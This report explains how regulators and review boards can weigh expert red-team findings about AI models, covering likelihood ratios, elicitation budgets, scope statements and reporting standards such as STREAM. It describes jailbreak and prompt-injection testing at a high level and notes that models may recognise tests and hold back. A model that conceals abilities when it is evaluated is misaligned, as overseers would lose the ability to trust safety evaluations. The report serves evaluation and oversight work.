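# Expert red-team reports on AI models as evidence: what they must document and how to weigh them

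## What a red-team finding is and what an adjudicator has to decide

In red teaming, people or programs test an AI system by deliberately trying to make it do something harmful or forbidden. Companies that build large models do this before release, and outside specialists do it too, usually with the company's cooperation. The testers may be hackers, biologists or weapons experts. They report much of what they learn in prose, describing what they tried, how the system responded and what they concluded. A *finding* is a statement in a red-team report that the system did a particular thing, or that the testers could not get it to.

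Companies, and more recently legislators, have set rules under which a developer is supposed to add protections to a model or hold it back once it reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. An adjudicator has to decide whether the evidence, including red-team findings, shows that the model has reached that level. The adjudicator may be a regulator, a court, a company's review board, or the expert panel of a future treaty. A red-team report is hard to judge when experts elicited an ability that standard tests did not detect and their own account is most of the evidence.

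The term "red team" comes from military exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Cybersecurity specialists adopted the term for people who attack a network to find its weaknesses, and AI developers borrowed it from them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly defines a red team as a group of people who look for vulnerabilities in a system by attacking it. At that time, the companies that built the most advanced models also did most of the red teaming on them.

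### The terms, in one example

A hypothetical developer has promised extra protections if its model can break into an ordinary company's network without human help. The promise sets a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule or commitment requires action.

The developer starts with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. This one has 200 hacking puzzles, and the model solves 60. Anyone with the puzzles and the model can run the test again, and the developer can compare the score with that of last year's model. The score does not establish whether the model could break into a company.

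So the developer also invites a red team of four professional network attackers to spend two weeks with the model and a replica of a company network. The team has no fixed list of tasks and changes its approach as it learns how the model behaves. Its members spend much of their time on *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, added software or further training. A model that makes no progress when simply asked to attack the network may make substantial progress with hacking tools and more time to run.

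An *uplift study* instead measures how much the model helps people. The developer might give sixty volunteers the same intrusion task, let half use the model and the internet and the other half only the internet, and calculate the uplift as the difference between the two groups' results.

Finally, the version that the public will use refuses requests to attack networks, and a monitoring system closes the accounts of people who keep asking. Refusals, filters, monitors and account controls are *safeguards*. They are meant to stop people from misusing an ability, but they don't remove it. If the four attackers worked only on the public version and it refused them for two weeks, they learned something about the refusals but very little about whether the model could break into a network.

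Real reports often leave this last distinction vague. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) published takeaways from its December 2024 workshop on AI testing, which included people from universities, government and industry. It found the line between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear because people use the two terms interchangeably. It also made a suggestion directly relevant to thresholds, that a team testing a model's guardrails should perhaps always have an unguarded version for comparison. If an adjudicator has results only from the guarded version, and all of them are failures, they provide almost no evidence about the model's ability.

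The workshop's participants also acknowledged that there are currently no best practices for red teaming an AI model. They generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, though CSET notes that some red-teamers and researchers dispute even that. Half a year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reported no consensus in the field on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and relayed the concern that some exercises are more performance than risk reduction. Developers have at times made modest claims for the practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation.

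Evaluators told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that, as of October 2026, there were still no standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports include, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted a list of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Without an accepted method to compare the expert's work against, an adjudicator has to weigh the evidence by the details of the particular test.

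### What a success shows and what a failure shows

Suppose the four attackers get the invented model to take over the replica network once. If the result is genuine, it shows that the model can do this with those tools and that help. A single success like this is an *existence proof*. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, and the next forty attempts might all fail.

If the two weeks pass without a takeover, the adjudicator knows only that four particular people, with the tools and time they had, did not manage one. A fifth tester might have, or the same four might have in a third week. CSET says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. It recommends treating the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and observes that people tend to take them as an assurance of safety instead.

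Test conditions can be narrow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to assess the Astra model before public release. According to NPR, it got four. The AEF-1 conditions state that an independent evaluation often needs twenty or more. If a four-day test had found nothing, the lack of time would be a large part of the explanation.

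A red team can also find nothing because the model held back. Evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. If a model holds back in this way, the red team's report will be as empty as if the model lacked the ability.

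Still, a success counts as an existence proof only if it happened as described and the model did the work, and testers can be wrong on both points. Failures can also be informative. If the four attackers had broken into the same network with a comparable model on each of their last ten attempts, their failure with this one would be substantial evidence. To judge how substantial, the adjudicator needs a way to compare successes and failures on one scale.

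### The likelihood ratio

That scale is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way and so tells the adjudicator nothing. Ratios above 1 support the claim, and ratios below 1 count against it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds (the chance that something is so, divided by the chance that it is not):

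odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before opening the report on the invented model, a panel thinks there is a 20% chance the model has crossed the threshold, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The panel also judges that testers like these would report a takeover 60 times in 100 if the model had the ability and 10 times in 100 if it did not. The false reports would come from someone misreading a log or doing the decisive step themselves without noticing.

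The panel starts at a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. A reported takeover has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 10, or 6, which raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. A reported failure has a ratio of 40 to 90, or about 0.44, which lowers the odds to about 0.11 and the probability to 10%.

That lopsidedness comes from the numbers the panel chose. If the testers were much better, and would report a takeover 95 times in 100 when the model could do it, the ratio for a failure would drop to 5/90, and the probability that the model can do it would fall from 20% to about 1.4%. A failure by very good testers can therefore be strong evidence that the model can't do it.

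Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AI safety tests in general. Kaur is the sole author, works at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, and acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The main bound goes back to a 1983 medical statistics article. The paper is useful because it shows which claims a given test can support.

Kaur starts with the benchmark and uses AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, as the running example. The two hypotheses concern how often the model produces harmful output, and the rate under "acceptable risk" is half the rate under "elevated risk". The likelihood ratios below follow from Kaur's formulas. A ratio above 1 points to elevated risk, and a ratio below 1 points to acceptable risk.

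| Harm rate under elevated risk | No harmful output in 520 prompts | One harmful output in 520 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When the harm is rare, a clean result is very little evidence of safety, because a model that sometimes does harm would probably produce one too. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 for a harm ten times rarer. These figures treat each prompt as an independent trial, which overstates the evidence the benchmark provides. Prompt writers tend to write groups of paraphrases, and by Kaur's correction, groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 would make 520 prompts equivalent to roughly 270 independent ones.

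The top row shows the opposite case. If the dangerous version of the model would cause harm once in 100 prompts, 520 prompts without any harm are good evidence that the model is not that version, by a factor of about 14. Kaur concludes that above a certain harm rate, a test with no harmful results outweighs a single reproduced failure, and argues from this that critics have gone too far in dismissing benchmarks.

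It would be a mistake to cite the paper as showing that a clean benchmark can cancel an expert's success. If a dangerous model's harm rate is 1 in 100, it should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a single harmful output also favours acceptable risk. A single harmful output and a clean result favour opposite conclusions only when that rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000, and the clean result is the stronger evidence only when the rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. The clean result therefore outweighs an opposing harmful output only in the narrow range between those two rates.

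It would also be a mistake because all these ratios concern how *often* harm occurs, while a capability threshold usually depends on whether the model can do the thing at all. Kaur treats capability as a separate question. On that question, a reproduced success counts for more when the procedure is less likely to give a false positive, and a clean benchmark counts for almost nothing.

For expert red teaming, the most important part of the paper replaces the harm rate with two other numbers: how often a testing procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, and how often it succeeds against one that is not dangerous. Kaur's illustrative procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of the others. One failed campaign with it multiplies the odds that the model is not dangerous by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the procedure's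 success rates were instead 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together would provide less evidence than that single one, so a high success rate alone is a poor measure of a procedure's worth.

Kaur warns that when an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

Hardly anybody knows these two numbers. Kaur made up the 90, 85 and 10 to show the structure. To measure the first number, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the ability, so they can count how often their procedure brings it out. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the resulting rate. The second number is even harder to measure. And if a model behaves differently once it infers that it is being tested, a rate measured on the reference model will overstate how strongly a failure to bring out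 the ability suggests that the model lacks it.

Testing can't determine how sure an adjudicator must be that a model is safe before allowing its release. Kaur derives this from how bad the two possible mistakes are. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, the adjudicator should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. For the invented model, if "over the threshold" means "unsafe without extra protections", those odds were 1 to 9 after the ordinary testers failed and 1 to 72 after the excellent testers failed. Neither result is enough to allow release without extra protections. Choosing the figure of one hundred is a judgement about harm and money, on which the red team has no special authority.

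### Who rules on findings today

No AI treaty yet gives a panel of experts the job of ruling on what a model can do. Companies mostly judge their own models against thresholds they wrote themselves. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, lists the governing documents as they stood that year. They included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies have since replaced some of these versions, which is a reason to check the date of any threshold that a report cites.

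In the United States, third-party evaluation remains voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that the document signals no government regulation for now, and that no law anywhere obliges developers to submit to third-party evaluation.

The European Union has gone furthest toward creating an adjudicator with legal powers. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most powerful models and can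 affect public health, safety, security or society across the Union. According to *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission presumes systemic risk for models whose training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 55 requires providers to test their models, document the testing and reduce risks. A provider that tested but kept no record has therefore not complied. The article doesn't set a level of ability at which a model becomes unacceptable, and leaves that decision to others.

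Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, on request. The Commission's *General FAQ* covers this duty, and Annex XI to the Act lists what the documentation must contain.

The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts prepared the Code, which is voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to its page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a European harmonised standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of having met the law's obligations.

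Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the purpose is to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and the methods must match both what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include changes to computing time, tools and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). When a report says that testers failed to elicit a capability, an adjudicator can therefore ask whether they used as much effort and as many resources as likely misusers would.

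The same organisation's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule that qualified, independent outside evaluators must assess the model. They need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The provider must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Access to those versions addresses CSET's point about unguarded versions.

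A provider may skip outside evaluation if its model is already proven comparably safe or if the provider cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Because of these two exceptions, and because signing the code is voluntary, NPR's description of outside evaluation in Europe as recommended but not required is about right.

Two further provisions of the Code affect how an adjudicator should read a signatory's report. First, the demanding testing rules in Appendix 3 apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete at least before it places a model on the market. The lighter evaluations that the Code provides for during development, such as automated ones, need not meet those rules, so a report from that stage may be limited without breaching the Code. Second, signatories define their own tiers of systemic risk and must describe and justify them. Even in Europe, then, the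 company usually sets the thresholds, and the Commission judges whether they and the testing behind them satisfy the law.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its powers include requests for information, access to the model and recalls. Access is the most important of these for red-team evidence, because it lets the regulator have someone repeat the test instead of relying only on the testers' written account. Outsiders will probably see little of how the Commission decides, because Article 55 puts any information obtained under it, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules.

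## Fix the claim, the system tested and the elicitation effort

A careful expert red team can still reach a conclusion that its work doesn't support. For example, testers might attack only a model's refusals and then draw conclusions about its abilities. Before asking whether a finding is true, an adjudicator needs to know what the testers claim, which system they tested and how hard they tried to elicit the behavior in question.

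### Which claim the evidence supports

OpenAI's post *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts outside evaluators' claims into three types. Each type calls for a different *harness*, OpenAI's word for everything around the model that lets it carry out a task: the prompts, tools, memory and the program that decides when to try again.

| Claim | What the testers have to do | What they have to report |
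| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do this type of task when the setup brings out its best credible performance | Use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the budget, and why the setup is a fair proxy for the claimed ability |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards hold against a given behaviour or attack | Mount the strongest credible attack that the feared adversary could mount | Which safeguards were active, the general strategy, the harness and the effort |
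| Comparison: one system outperforms another | Hold tasks, scoring and budget fixed, with one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared setup, its cost and its known limits |

Suppose the four attackers from the invented example produce a transcript in which the model takes over the replica network. They used the unguarded version and a harness they wrote themselves. If the transcript is genuine, it supports a claim of capability under strong elicitation. It is not evidence about the safeguards, which weren't active. It also doesn't show that this model is more dangerous than last year's, which might have taken over the network too if the attackers had given it the new harness.

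Suppose the attackers used the public version, got past its refusals, obtained a written plan for breaking into a company and stopped there. The transcript shows that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't show whether the model can take over a network, because nobody tried the plan. If the public version had gone on to take over the replica network, the same transcript would support both claims.

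OpenAI reports that expert red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. They used it to obtain forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. This is strong evidence about GPT-5.5's safeguards. How well it shows that GPT-5.5 can break into companies depends on the quality of the content, which somebody would have to test separately.

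OpenAI leaves out claims about what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its operators, because researchers don't yet understand how the harness affects those results. An adjudicator who meets such a claim shouldn't force it into one of the three types.

Authors also move from measurements to verdicts. "The model took over the network in one of nine attempts" is a measurement, but "the model remains below the threshold" is a verdict, which needs a definition of the threshold and some reason to think that nine attempts were enough. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors list every such verdict in a *claim inventory*, with its scope, the material a reviewer would need to check it and the remaining uncertainty. The proposal is for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference,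 but an adjudicator can draw up the same list for any report that lacks one. The paper also argues that developers who summarise a red-team exercise almost never publish its protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold, though this is a general judgement and not a count of reports.

It also matters when the testers settled on the claim. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), cybersecurity red teams agree the scope, the threat they will imitate and the rules with the host organisation before they begin, and AI red-teamers have not yet shown the same commitment. Settling on the claim late is a minor fault when an attack succeeds, because a takeover in the second week still counts even if nobody planned to look for one.

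When a red team reports no sign of a risk, its instructions matter a great deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which draws on earlier exercises and on simulations, found that the risk area named in the instructions changed what the exercise elicited about as much as the choice of model did. If a sponsor tells a team to look for network intrusion, the team's silence about biological weapons is not evidence about that risk. An adjudicator should ask for the instructions, or for a description of them if the sponsor can't release the text.

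### Which system the testers had

Vishwarupe and colleagues want a *scope statement* attached to each claim, covering four things:

- The system. It may be a checkpoint (a version saved during training), the launch candidate, a version with relaxed refusals, a stand-in for the product or the product itself.
- The environment, which may be offline, live or a protected copy of the live service.
- The components in place around the model, such as elicitation software, scoring, monitoring, and people who can step in.
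- The known uncertainty. This includes differences between the test and real use, the error rate of any model that graded the answers, and the chance that the tested model recognised a test.

If authors omit the statement, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the claim as limited in scope, whether its evidence is in the public, confidential or restricted disclosure tier.

The sample scope statement in their appendix shows how much a reader can learn from a few lines. It accompanies an invented paper, based on 2,400 prompts, whose title claims that refusal training keeps a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons below a critical threshold. According to the statement, the testers used a launch candidate with relaxed refusals and every safeguard off, and prompted it directly, without agent software. They had not estimated the grader's error rate or controlled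 for the model detecting that it was being tested.

The testers relaxed the refusals, so the result can't show what the refusal training achieved. It also reveals little about what the model could do for someone who tried harder, because the testers only asked direct questions. A reader with only the title and the number of prompts couldn't know either of these things.

The exact version matters even when the model's name stays the same. When AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

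The gap between the two checkpoints, 3 versus 6 out of 10, is weak evidence by itself that the model had improved. If they were equally able, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence. A red-team report on "Mythos Preview" that gives no checkpoint or date could describe either version.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to say whether they tested the version they released. If they didn't, they should estimate how the two versions differ in ability. Developers should also name the safeguards that were active, say whether testers tried to bypass them, and report how often refusals interfered with testing.

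Even an unguarded version may understate a model's maximum ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model report in which the guarded version scored higher than the unguarded one on two chemical and biological tests. This suggests that the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's skills, so a careful team tests both versions.

The same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, the company that runs it on its servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, warns of this. The guidance recommends recording the provider and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

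### How much effort the testers made

An adjudicator can do nothing with the phrase "extensive red teaming by leading experts". McCaslin and colleagues offer much more useful sample wording, in which an internal team spent 240 person-hours over six weeks on ways around the safeguards, then another 12 on one evaluation where the model kept refusing. The table below gives the same kind of detail for the four attackers, with invented figures. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure how much computing a test used.

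| What to state | Entry for the invented test | What it lets a panel judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person-hours | Four testers for two weeks, 320 hours, 90 of them spent writing the harness | Whether a likely attacker could match the labour |
| Tokens | Up to 10 million per attempt, nine attempts | Whether the attempts ended too early |
| Money | $48,000 in fees, $2,000 in model use | Whether a likely attacker could pay |
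| Access | Unguarded version, no further training, no view of the model's written reasoning | Which methods the team could not try |
| Surrounding software | Own harness, standard hacking tools, memory that lasts through long runs | Whether the setup held the model back |
| Stopping point | The contract ended while the model was still getting further on each attempt | Whether a failure came from the model or from the calendar |

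The reason the team stopped testing is the easiest entry to leave out. A team may stop because it succeeded, because it ran out of time or money, or because further work was producing nothing new. Only the last gives an adjudicator some reason to think that a failure to elicit a capability reflects the model's limits.

### Why a result on a rising curve is a lower bound

The same model often does more when it may spend more. OpenAI reports that in AISI's cyber range evaluation, performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still improving at the highest budget. (A cyber range is a simulated network that testers or models attack.)

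If a model's score is still rising with the token budget when testing stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Any attempt that succeeds within 10 million tokens would also have succeeded under a limit of 100 million, so raising the limit can add successes but can't remove them. A larger budget would probably have produced more successes, but nobody knows how many. OpenAI advises describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, and stating clearly that it is a lower bound.

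OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. But AISI, an independent government body, has reached the same view on budgets. Its *More compute, more capability* describes tests in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the replica network in the invented example were as hard, the attackers' limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would have been too low for any of those models to finish.

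This changes how much a failure should lower the panel's probability. In the earlier calculation, a failure halved it from 20% to 10%. Suppose instead that the budget was so small that even a model with the ability would lead to a reported takeover only 12 times in 100, compared with 10 in 100 for a model without it. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 88 to 90, or about 0.98, and a failure after two weeks of expert work lowers the panel's probability only from 20% to 19.6%.

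AISI also measures *time horizon*, here the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. On narrow cyber tasks, the best recent models reached about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a threshold were set at a professional attacker's full working day, the same model could fall below or above it depending on the evaluator's token budget.

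More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model that gives laboratory advice often can't check whether the procedure would work, so expert hours may matter more than tokens in a biology red team.

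A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either, since a better harness might improve its performance. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in the model's context. Testers who left that feature out could have seen performance level off and mistaken the harness's limit for the model's.

### Effort beyond what the feared actor could afford

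Testers can also spend too much. OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound whenever a threshold specifies who the attacker is. McCaslin and colleagues describe a sample threat from a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and roughly $15,000. If a threshold concerned such a group, a success that took professionals 320 hours and $50,000 would not show that the model had crossed it.

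The hypothetical developer's threshold is a break-in without human help, and its wording doesn't specify who would carry out the break-in. The cost of the harness therefore doesn't matter, but any steering by the testers during the break-in counts against the finding. An adjudicator has to read the threshold's wording before deciding whether the testers helped the model too much.

Readers should be slow to dismiss a success just because it took a lot of time or money. A method can take much longer to find than to use. Experts may need 300 hours to build a harness that a novice can copy in a minute, so a report should give the two figures separately. Prices also fall, and AISI notes that abilities too expensive to use at one time may later become cheap.

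An attacker may also be able to afford a low success rate, which is why OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success. In AISI's earlier test, Mythos Preview made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and succeeded three times, so each success took at most about 333 million tokens on average. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that is under $1,700 per success.

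### The STREAM standard and what model reports leave out

STREAM is the most detailed checklist for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues, from research groups including GovAI, METR and SecureBio, wrote it after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories. A reader gives the report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

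STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a developer can earn full marks by fully describing a bad test. This is intentional, because the description lets others see that the test was bad. If details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can still earn the marks by sharing them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, applied it to three published model reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. No report met the other seven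 even partly.

The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion. The last two omissions are the most damaging for a threshold decision. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. If the developer never said what would have changed its mind, it could have interpreted any result as reassuring.

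Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined tally suggests. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

One of the study's examples shows how a missing detail can hide a real change. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder format, in which the model must find all the correct answers. When they ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could easily have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

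Reed and colleagues caution that they looked at three reports from one short period and that other readers might score some items differently. Before finishing, they sent their assessments to the companies and invited objections. Reporting seemed to them to have become more detailed over time, so an adjudicator shouldn't assume that a 2026 report has the same gaps.

Their study left out red teaming because STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to matter for red teaming too, but warn that they aren't sufficient and that some would need adapting. They don't say which. A reasonable sorting would be:

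| STREAM category | Criteria | Use for a red-team report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Carries over. A redacted extract from the decisive exchange replaces the example question. |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Mostly falls away, since there is no fixed question list or answer key. The criteria on human graders remain useful: who decided that an attempt had succeeded, by what rule, and whether they agreed. |
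| Model elicitation | 3 | Carries over whole: version, safeguards and elicitation methods. |
| Model performance | 3 | Needs adapting. Counts of attempts and successes replace average scores. |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Needs adapting. The natural baseline is what the same experts achieve without the model. |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Carries over, above all the conditions that would have changed the conclusion. |

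McCaslin and colleagues plan to revise version 1 of their standard, so a reviewer should check whether a later edition exists and whether it covers red teaming. Newer official guidance has the same gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-team testing from its July 2026 document, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, concerns automated benchmarks.

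*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets a shorter minimum of five items for evaluations of any kind: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. It advises evaluators to withhold attack techniques from the public but allows them to share the details with trusted bodies. A regulator or treaty panel could reasonably expect to be one of those bodies.

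## Check who the testers were and what skill they brought

ISED's five items include conflicts of interest, such as testers' financial ties to the developer, but not the testers' skill. OpenAI's list of what an evaluation report should contain has no entry for skill either. Yet the same two weeks of work can be strong or weak evidence depending on who did it. The word "expert" in a report doesn't settle the matter, because it can refer to any of three skills:

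- knowledge of the harmful field, such as network intrusion or virology
- skill at eliciting abilities from AI models
- skill at judging whether a model's output is correct and dangerous

A veteran network attacker may have little practice with AI models, and someone who is very good at getting answers out of them may be unable to tell a working intrusion plan from one that only sounds plausible. OpenAI already divides some of this work among its outside testers. Red-teamers try to break particular safeguards, while subject-matter experts probe the model directly and record their assessments in structured surveys.

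### Why each skill matters in both directions

If the four attackers in the invented example knew little about networks, they might not recognise a promising suggestion from the model or know what to ask next, so their failure would be weak evidence about the model. Experienced attackers may pick the best of the model's five suggestions and correct its mistakes without noticing how much they are contributing. Their success would then partly reflect their own knowledge.

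*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. Without one, the adjudicator has to rely mainly on the testers' background to estimate how much they contributed. CSET adds that how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends on the attacker's existing expertise, so a finding by veterans may not hold for novices. It also warns that developers choose red teams based on their own predictions about a model's effects, so the testers' expertise may not fit the goals of the exercise.

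Testers' skill at eliciting a model's capabilities affects results even when they have plenty of time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so a report based only on those novices would have understated what the models could do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, raises the possibility that effective use takes more prompting expertise than its participants had after four hours of training.

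A success by very skilled elicitors, like one that took great effort, is weak evidence about a threshold that concerns novices.

A tester with poor judgement may miss a real success or report a false one. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since some produce nothing dangerous or usable. Practitioners were unsure whether to call a response harmful as soon as the model engaged with a harmful request, or only if the information was accurate and someone could act on it. Only the second rule makes sense for a capability threshold, and testers must know the field to apply it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings that differed by 100 points between differently worded prompts with the same dangerous meaning, and attributes this to raters responding to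 surface wording.

### How much testers differ

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early large study from Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and collected 38,961 attacks. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated each worker's effectiveness and found that some were particularly good at provoking harmful responses. They had assigned workers to models at random, and controlling for differences in effectiveness didn't significantly change their main comparisons between models. A claim that one model is easier to attack than another can therefore hold even when testers differ in skill, if they are assigned at random, but random assignment doesn't protect a claim that a model can't do something.

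More recent evidence comes from a ten-day competition that two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed its 217 active teams. Of the 124 teams that solved at least ten of the eleven tasks, 73 solved the hardest one. Only one of the other 93 teams solved it, and about half of them never tried it.

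Suppose the hardest task stands for an ability that a model really has. Four teams picked at random from the stronger group would all fail only about 3% of the time, while four from the weaker group would all fail about 96% of the time. If a panel starts at a 20% probability that the model has the ability, and no team ever reports a false success, failure by the stronger four lowers that probability to below 1%, and failure by the weaker four lowers it to 19%. The real contrast is probably smaller, because the hardest task itself counted towards the ten that defined the stronger group. A sponsor choosing teams beforehand could not have separated the stronger from the weaker so accurately.

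In a larger competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant hidden instructions in material that AI agents were reading, and 8,648 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The organisers hid the models' names so that people couldn't concentrate on a favourite target, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

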